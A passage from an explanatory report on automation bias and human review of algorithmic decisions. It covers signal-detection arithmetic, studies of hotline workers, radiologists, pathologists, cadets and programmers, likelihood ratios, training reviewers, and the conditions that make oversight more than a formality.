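*eu* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or *u*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

When 5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only by overriding wrong outputs at more than 19 times the rate of right ones. In the example, the ratio is only six. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 300 errors, the same reviewer would cut the errors to 190. This is another reason to refer doubtful cases to a reviewer instead of having someone check everything.

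The count of 115 weights all errors equally. The review would still be worthwhile if each of the 30 errors it corrected would have done more than about 3.2 times as much harm as each of the 95 it introduced.

The theory also explains why telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help. Suppose each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer overrides any output that looks worse than some personal cut-off. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

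*d*′ = *z*(*u*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In the example, *d*′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. A more sceptical reviewer has a lower cut-off but the same *d*′.

| Reviewer | *d*′ | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely overrides | 1.5 | 21% | 1% | 49 |
| As in the example | 1.5 | 60% | 10% | 115 |
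| Often overrides | 1.5 | 84% | 30% | 293 |
| Has better evidence | 3.0 | 75% | 1% | 22 |

With a *d*′ of 1.5, even the best possible cut-off would remove only about three of the 50 errors. Making reviewers more sceptical, with no other change, reduces automation bias but increases algorithm aversion. To reduce both, reviewers need something that makes wrong outputs easier to distinguish from correct ones, such as a second record to compare with the first.

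### The Allegheny child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence that people can resist wrong outputs comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records to predict whether each child will be removed from home and whether someone will call about the child again, and it shows the worker the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool flags the investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

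The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because live database queries had returned zeros in place of the true values, much like the housing office's failed query to the birth register. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores that workers saw. The two were usually equal or close. The study covered 11,802 referrals and excluded those that the law required the county to investigate.

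Workers took the tool into account but did not simply obey it. After the launch, the county still investigated about 45% of referrals overall, but it investigated a larger share of those whose recalculated scores called for a flag, 71% compared with 58% before.

| Referrals | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11–15, lower than it should have been | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
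| All referrals shown with a flag | 66% |
| Referrals shown with a flag by mistake | 57% |

If workers had relied on the score alone, the first two rates would have been the same. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11–15, more than half led the county to provide services to the family when the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated the highest-risk referrals about equally often whether the flag appeared correctly or the shown removal score was more than 12 points too low.

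These results show that workers often decided well despite a wrong score, but not that they knew it was wrong. The tool displayed no inputs, so they could not see the zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, or might instead have led workers to trust the summary and stop opening the original files.

In 2022 the same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the data in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. They found that the fault had not affected referrals at random. Among investigated referrals with the same recalculated score (the score the tool should have displayed), those whose displayed scores were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. Workers may therefore have been responding to dangers that even a correct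 score would have understated.

Because of the fault, 1,958 referrals in the reanalysis lacked a flag they should have had, but only 41 had a flag by mistake. The evidence that workers avoided errors of omission is strong. For errors of commission, the researchers found a slight tendency towards automation bias. Workers seemed more likely to investigate the 41 wrongly flagged referrals than similar ones without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' standard. With so few cases, the 57% in the table could easily be 15 points too high or too low, so its difference from 66% is weak evidence that workers recognised mistaken flags.

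### Radiologists given wrong advice

A laboratory experiment on mammograms, breast X-rays used to look for cancer, had a much less encouraging result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

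| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave, because the comparison is with right advice rather than with no advice. The researchers also wrote the suggestions themselves, the error rate was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

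In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

AI support can mislead people in such cases and still be useful overall if those cases are rare. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also covers, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

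### Programmers overseeing an AI agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. To find a hidden defect, a participant had to read the code closely, compare it with the written requirements or run further tests.

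Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. An operator therefore cannot identify failed reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Visible activity is not a good guide either, since participants spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%), perhaps because they were reading.

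People also commonly rely on passed checks outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that professional developers who oversee coding agents sometimes treat test results as guarantees that the code is correct. The Plymouth officers similarly relied on a match between a plate and a list.

### Pathologists and West Point cadets

Two other experiments found much lower rates of automation bias, though partly because of how the researchers counted.

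Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum for a common DNA test. If the true figure was 30%, for example, an expert who first said 28% and then said 20% after seeing the AI's estimate had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

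The AI reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But when its advice led them to move an estimate across the 25% threshold, they gave up a right answer slightly more often (38 times) than they corrected a wrong one (29 times). Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 estimates made with the AI.

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same test. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture showed enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison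 group in 9.0%.

These low percentages cannot be compared with the mammography results because their denominators include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The 7% pathology figure would also be higher if calculated only from cases with wrong advice.

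The study also reports algorithm aversion, meaning not switching when the advice was right, in 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. These figures probably exaggerate aversion. The cadets' 516 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

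The difference between cadets and the public does not prove that military education protects against automation bias. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before AI tools became widespread. The cadets were also far better at the task, scoring 77% in practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, little better than guessing. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

People may respond to advice in much the same way whatever its source. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made no clear difference. Sánchez similarly reports an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

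### Why the results differ

Hotline workers overrode many wrong scores, while most radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success, but their study could not test these reasons because every worker had the same tool and working conditions. The other studies provide some evidence about which reasons are correct.

One is that workers had *independent access to the facts*. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open county files that still held the correct values, because the fault affected only the tool's calculation. Reviewers need such a source, but it is not enough. The radiologists had the mammogram and the programmers could read and run the code, yet both groups missed most of the errors. The hotline workers may have had an advantage because the caller gave them information that the tool lacked, whereas a radiologist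 and an AI normally judge the same image. None of these studies varied that factor, so its importance is conjecture.

More evidence supports *prior unaided experience* as a reason reviewers notice wrong outputs. Many hotline workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, though they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that task knowledge matters more than familiarity with the tool.

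Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that pathology experts with more than 15 years of practice relied less on the AI than those with under five. The more experienced group scored about 0.18 lower on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it completely. Someone who moves from 20% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 40% scores 0.5. Experts who rely less on the AI will also make less use of its good advice.

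These comparisons are all between people who already differed in experience, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect. Experienced people may also lose skill once they start using AI. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of unaided examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared only the three months before and after, so a change in patients could explain the drop. If the decline in skill is real, an office that relies on staff who learned the work unaided to catch wrong outputs will gradually lose that protection, even if none of them leave.

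Time pressure is the only condition these studies varied experimentally. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Their average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant increase. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but in those cases their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a real difference in how often they switched. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a long queue.

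The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect takes time, so the difference does not show that an extra five minutes would have helped.

The case for *authority to override* rests more on reasoning than on evidence. A reviewer who notices an error cannot correct it without permission to change the decision. The hotline workers used their authority to close about a third of flagged referrals without an investigation. They showed signs of automation bias where they needed a supervisor's approval to override, which may have discouraged them from doing so. But a flag is also a stronger warning than a score, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The radiologists in the experiment could choose any rating and still followed wrong suggestions, so authority alone does not prevent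 automation bias.

Two other differences between the studies may matter. The pathologists and cadets gave their own answers before they saw any advice, which may have made them less willing to change them, though Fogliato and colleagues report that experiments on this approach have had mixed results. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks such as diagnosis, where the answer is already a fact, while most evidence of algorithm aversion comes from forecasts. The hotline tool makes forecasts, so its users may have been more willing to doubt it than a radiologist would be to doubt a diagnostic tool.

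How often errors occur also affects whether people notice them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This finding has experimental support, though not from the studies described above. In the mammography experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong and radiologists still followed many of them, so frequent errors do not always make people cautious.

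People may also need to find out that an error has occurred. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of that rise, since there was no group without feedback. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Across all tasks, programmers fixed 40% of hidden defects after a previous visible failure and 39% without one. A warning may therefore make people more attentive for a short time, but the evidence is weak.

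Rare errors make review harder in two ways. Suppose the housing office reduces its software's error rate from 5% to 1%. Reviewers who check every case will then see one wrong output in 100, so they have less reason to stay alert. Their review will also reduce the number of errors only if they override wrong outputs at more than 99 times the rate of right ones, up from 19 times. If the office sends them only cases with old, missing or conflicting data, where perhaps one output in six is wrong, they need to override wrong outputs at only a little over five times the rate of right ones.

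## Teaching people to weigh model output as evidence

Experienced staff tend to resist wrong outputs better than beginners do, but a housing office cannot wait years for new reviewers to gain that experience. It can instead give them a short course that explains how much an output should change their minds. Teaching people to recognise which outputs are wrong has proved harder.

### What a flag is worth

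Suppose the office's software flags applications that may be fraudulent. One application in 100 is fraudulent, and the software flags 90% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones. A flagged application then has only about a 15% chance of being fraudulent, though a reviewer who sees the flag might conclude that the applicant is probably lying.

Counting cases makes it easier to see how likely a flagged application is to be fraudulent. In an example with 10,000 applications, 100 are fraudulent, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged applications are fraudulent.

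The *likelihood ratio* gives the same answer. It is the share of true cases that receive a flag divided by the share of other cases that do, here 90% / 5% = 18. The rule is

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the flag come from the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are true. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 99, and 18 / (18 + 99) is 15%.

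The ratio describes the strength of the flag alone, so a reviewer can use it with different base rates.

| Share of applications that are fraudulent | Chance of fraud after a flag |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 10% / 95%, or about 0.1, which lowers the chance of fraud from 1% to about 0.1%.

A reviewer who finds more evidence can multiply the odds again. If an unexplained bank deposit is ten times as common among fraudulent applicants as among honest ones, finding one raises the chance of fraud from 15% to 65%. This works only if the deposit and the flag are independent evidence. A second program that reads the same income record would add little, because a mistake in that record would affect both programs.

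People often ignore the base rate, even in their own profession. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, a woman who tests positive has about a 7% chance of having it, but some physicians answer 80%. Researchers have proposed using counts, such as "one out of 1,000", to make the calculation easier. Aitken and Taroni write in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, a primer for legal professionals, that lawyers and judges have similar trouble with probability.

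Software can also give its users a false idea of the base rate. In an online experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used an AI tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the tool, trained on data with too many dengue cases, made it harder for people to judge when to rely on its advice. The tool's bias and the users' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. A housing office that trained its fraud model mainly on suspicious applications could mislead its reviewers in the same way.

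### How record error limits the evidence

Now suppose the office buys a better model, which flags 99% of fraudulent applications and only 0.1% of honest ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 990. The developer measured those rates on accurate records. But in the office's data, a further 1% of honest applicants have someone else's income joined to their record, which triggers a flag.

| | Accurate records | Office's records |
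|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicants flagged | 99% | 99% |
| Honest applicants flagged | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 990 | 90 |
| Chance of fraud after a flag, at a 1% base rate | 91% | 48% |

A better model would hardly help, because even with no other false alarms, the ratio would rise only to 99% / 1%, or 99. In general, if a share *r* of the other cases have a record error that triggers a flag, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*r*.

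Checking the record can remove this limit in an individual case. If the employer confirms that the income belongs to the applicant, a joined record no longer explains the flag, and the chance of fraud goes back up to about 91%. If the income belongs to someone else, the flag has lost its basis. A reviewer who studied the model's score more closely would learn neither. (An office that measures false flags on its own live cases has already counted the record errors, and should not subtract for them again.)

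Forensic scientists have made the same argument about DNA. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, consider two ways in which a laboratory can report a match with the wrong person. Two people may have the same DNA profile by coincidence, with probability *m*, or the laboratory may make an error, such as swapping two samples, with probability *e*. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

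1 / (*m* + *e*(1 − *m*)).

When *m* is one in a billion, almost any realistic *e* matters far more. The table shows the odds, after such a match, that the sample came from the suspect.

| Probability of a false match through laboratory error | Suspect with fairly strong evidence against them (odds of 2 to 1 before the match) | Suspect found by searching a database (odds of 1 to 1,000 before the match) |
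|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 billion to 1 | 1 million to 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

Commentators at the time generally put the error rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Many courts required an estimate of the probability of a coincidental match, but none had rejected DNA evidence for lack of a valid error rate. Thompson and colleagues blame this partly on what they call the *false positive fallacy*, the belief that if a laboratory wrongly reports a match for only 1% of samples that don't match, 99% of its reported matches must be right. For suspects found by a database search, as in the last column, only about 9% of reported matches would be right.

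In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA completely from the attacker's, and the mixture looked like Durham's profile. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. A low probability of a coincidental match would not have protected him from that laboratory error.

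An average error rate may not fit a particular case. For example, laboratories usually test database samples and crime-scene samples at different times, so they are less likely to swap the two, but they can still misread the results. Reviewers can similarly be taught to ask which record errors could have produced a flag and whether this file could contain any of them.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

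People who understand the arithmetic may still miss a wrong output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

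| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages include the three cases with sound advice, and if both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

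The trial had no untrained group, so it shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice but doesn't show that training has no effect. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The later trial of a traffic-light display also recruited only trained doctors, as did *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to give it to some doctors and not to others, preferably at random.

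### How to tell whether training has worked

The usual goal is *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. More correct decisions do not prove that people have learned to do this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI advice, and the share of trials in which people correctly followed or overrode it ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The better presentations led people to follow the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes.

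A test that contains only wrong outputs can mislead in the opposite direction. Reviewers who have only become more suspicious will catch more errors, even though their *d*′, which measures how well they tell right outputs from wrong ones, has not changed. The office therefore also needs to count how many right outputs they overturn.

### Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

The simplest training is a one-sentence warning on the screen. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by which of two colours covered more of the picture. For the first 60 samples, they saw advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong about all ten samples of one type and right about the rest. They then sorted 25 more without advice. The table shows how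 often people made errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | With AI: warning | With AI: no warning | After AI: warning | After AI: no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2. AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3. Same message as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

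The first two experiments are encouraging. In the first, the warning did not appear to affect accuracy on the other samples, so people had not become suspicious of everything. Giving another group the same information by saying that 80% of the recommendations were correct left their error rate at 20%.

The third experiment largely repeated the second with new participants, but the warning's benefit during the AI-assisted phase almost disappeared. A comparison group that sorted all the samples without help made errors on only 4% of the first set, so the AI's advice caused most of the mistakes, with or without a warning. After the AI was switched off, people who had seen the warning did not differ significantly from this group, while people who had not seen it still made more errors. This suggests that the warning gave some protection against picking up the AI's bias, although the direct comparison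 between people with and without the warning (15% and 24% errors) is less conclusive.

Most AI-assisted participants in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and those who gave an estimate put the error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true figure of 17%. Many still followed the wrong advice. A reviewer can know how often a system is wrong without knowing which outputs are wrong. These participants could have found out by looking at the picture, but a reviewer with a faulty record may have nothing to check the output against.

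A stronger instruction did no better. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to classify geometric shapes or to tell real images from AI-generated ones, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except in a middle stretch where its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. All participants were told that the AI could make mistakes, and one group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

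| Average change in *d*′ with AI advice | Instruction to be cautious | Information only |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Right advice | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Wrong advice | −0.64 | −0.68 |

Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction made performance worse. The overall difference is tiny and could be due to chance, but the loss of benefit from correct advice is statistically clearer than any protection against wrong advice. At best, the instruction replaced one kind of error with another. It had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how often they accepted its advice.

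### Practice with feedback

Two experiments show how practice can go wrong, even though it ought to teach people more than a warning does. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports the first, in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Some participants first "debugged" the AI on eight practice reviews. They corrected the highlighted words that supposedly explained its answer, said whether the answer was right, and received feedback.

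The exercise did not improve participants' judgement of when the AI was right. They relied on it less afterwards, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. The design may have contributed to this, since the AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews. If it was normally more accurate, participants learned a false error rate. Fake reviews are also hard for people to detect, so participants had little independent evidence to check the advice against.

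*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial on logic questions in an experiment with 249 participants. The tutorial showed people the right answers and explained their mistakes, which made them better judges of their own ability. Those who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves did worse, perhaps because they began to feel superior to the AI. Across all participants, the improvement in reliance was not statistically significant. The effect of giving reviewers feedback on their own skill can therefore depend on whether they overrate or underrate themselves.

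An experiment on child-welfare screening, *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), had a more promising result. Workers at the Allegheny hotline had had little or no chance to learn about their scoring tool, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022). Screening decisions are also hard to mark right or wrong, because the outcome a tool predicts, such as a child's removal from home, is not exactly what the worker has to decide. The experiment therefore taught a different skill, *critical use*, which means comparing a prediction with information that the person has and the model lacks.

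Novices in this randomised online experiment practised on a series of cases where mistakes did no harm. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and their explanations drew on the written account of each case, which the model could not read. This suggests that they had learned to look for specific reasons to disagree, but it doesn't show that they were right to disagree.

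Experienced people's judgment is a limited standard for training novices. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) studied decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw only the label answered 66% of questions incorrectly, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. Novices trained to imitate the tutors would still follow a lot of wrong advice.

### Learning where the software fails

A course can also teach people the particular situations in which a system is unreliable. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method for preparing such a course automatically.

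1. Record how accurate people are without the AI, and when they choose to rely on it.
2. Search for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they should not, or ignore it when they should use it.
3. Have a language model describe each group in words. A program then looks for cases that the description wrongly includes or leaves out, and the language model revises it.
4. Teach people the resulting rules before they start work.

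One task was to spot traffic lights in noisy pictures taken from a car. A rule might advise people to ignore the AI on a highway at night and use its answer in a city by day. In one example, the third step changed the description "highway during the night" to an uncongested highway, because the first description also fit busy roads outside the group.

The training improved accuracy by 5.2% on traffic lights but had no effect on a second task, multiple-choice questions. On that second task, showing people the recommendations without training made them less accurate. The training's success may depend on whether the AI's failures follow a pattern that people can recognise. "At night" is easier to recognise than a type of exam question on which a language model is weak.

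Errors in records often follow such a pattern, as with the housing office's old household records. The office could teach reviewers to distrust "not overcrowded" when the record is old, and to accept it when the record is recent and agrees with school data. Reviewers need the second half of the rule as much as the first, because it helps them avoid overriding correct outputs.

### Designing an exercise

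Of the methods described here, rules about where a system fails and practice in using outside information are the most promising for teaching people to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The evidence for both is still thin. The rules worked in one of two tasks, and the practice was tested without an independent measure of correctness. The debugging exercise made people rely on the AI less without making them better at judging it. Telling people to be sceptical did not reduce their reliance overall, and they gained slightly less from correct advice. Warnings did somewhat better. They can prompt people to check, which helps when the correct answer is plainly visible, but even then the effect was unreliable.

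The office could build its exercise from past cases where home visits have established the truth. Reviewers would give their own answer from the file, see the software's output, decide whether to override it, and then learn the right answer and which document would have revealed it. Without knowing which document to look at, reviewers who are told the software was wrong would learn only to distrust it.

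Deciding how many errors to include in a practice set is difficult. If 5% of the software's outputs are wrong, a reviewer would have to work through about 400 typical cases to see 20 errors. A set with a higher error rate saves time but can teach reviewers to expect errors too often, as the debugging exercise may have done. The office can tell reviewers the true rate from the start and finish with a batch that matches it. It should then test them on new cases and count the wrong outputs they catch separately from the right ones they overturn.

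Little is known about how long the benefits of training last. Vicente and Matute measured their after-effect in the same session, which took about 14 minutes. A reviewer may work for months between courses and see mostly correct outputs, which could weaken the habit of checking. The rules can also go out of date when the developer retrains the model or the office cleans up its old records. Repeating the test after one month and six months would show whether reviewers had kept the skill. If the office trained half of its staff later than the others, it could also measure what the course had added, which was not possible in the trial of 44 doctors.

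## What makes human review more than a formality

Even a well-trained reviewer can correct a wrong output only if they have the right evidence, enough time and permission to change the decision. All three depend on how the organisation arranges the work, and the law covers only some of them.

### In, on and over the loop

People often describe a reviewer's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts.

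- A human *in the loop* must approve a decision before it takes effect. A housing officer signs every refusal.
- A human *on the loop* watches while the system acts and can step in. The software issues refusals by itself, and an officer can stop one before the letter goes out.
- A human *over the loop* does not handle single cases but sets the rules, watches the totals and can change or withdraw the system. A manager sees that refusals of large families have doubled and suspends the software.

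Terms for human oversight are not standard. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework uses "over the loop" for a supervisor who can take control during operation, which others would call "on the loop". A policy therefore needs to state what the person does and what happens if they do nothing. Without any action, a case stops if it needs the person's approval and goes through if the person only supervises.

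Adding a person to an automated decision process does not guarantee any review. An officer who signs everything produces the same decisions as software with no officer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports that some scholars call this "quasi-automation". Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. This does not prove that they deferred to it, since the ratings may have been right, but their signatures are not evidence of a separate judgement.

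### Five conditions

Real review requires at least five things.

- *Independent information.* The reviewer can consult evidence about the case that the score does not already reflect.
- *Competence.* The reviewer understands that evidence, the rules and the system's usual faults.
- *Time.* The reviewer can examine the evidence before the decision takes effect.
- *Authority.* The reviewer can change the decision.
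- *Willingness.* The reviewer has reason to use that authority when the evidence calls for it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective human review from Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which a tired reviewer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly.

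Strength in one condition does not make up for the lack of another. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement left its statisticians without access.

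### Three imaginary reviewers

A reviewer can have competence, time and authority and still add nothing if they see only the software's confidence score. Suppose the housing office's software makes 1,000 yes/no decisions, 50 of them wrong. If every score is 95%, the reviewer cannot tell the wrong decisions from the right ones. Overriding 100 at random would correct about five errors and create about 95, leaving about 140 errors. If the scores vary, the reviewer could override the decisions with the lowest scores, but the office could get the same result by changing the software's threshold.

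A second reviewer has the full file, including school records, but only 20 seconds per case. Comparing the household size with the school records takes four minutes, so the reviewer reads only the summary. Reviewing all 1,000 cases this way takes about five and a half hours. In the same time, the reviewer could check 83 cases properly. If the office chose those 83 for their old, missing or conflicting data, and one in six was wrong, the reviewer would have a fair chance of finding each of about 14 errors. Choosing cases carefully can therefore partly make up for the shortage of time, and an office that requires a person to see every case may get less review than one that has people check only selected cases.

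The third reviewer has information and time but may override only with a supervisor's consent. The effect of this rule depends on which overrides the supervisor approves. In the earlier signal detection example, a reviewer overrode 30 of 50 wrong outputs but also 95 correct ones.

| Supervisor | Right overrides approved | Mistaken overrides approved | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent needed | 30 of 30 | 95 of 95 | 115 |
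| Examines the evidence | 24 of 30 | 19 of 95 | 45 |
| Approves one in five regardless | 6 of 30 | 19 of 95 | 63 |

A supervisor who examines the evidence acts as a second reviewer and turns a harmful review into a slightly useful one. A supervisor who simply discourages overrides also limits the damage from a poor reviewer, but causes a good reviewer to correct fewer errors. In the same example, the reviewer with better evidence would cut the errors from 50 to 22 without a supervisor, but only to 44 if the supervisor approved one override in five.

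These figures assume that the reviewer always asks, but a consent rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, and some reviewers will stop asking. The EDPS notes that people may also avoid overriding the system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EDPS paper, lists freedom from such consequences as part of real authority. An office that wants a second opinion on overrides could reduce the imbalance by having the supervisor also examine a random sample of agreements.

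### Article 22 of the GDPR
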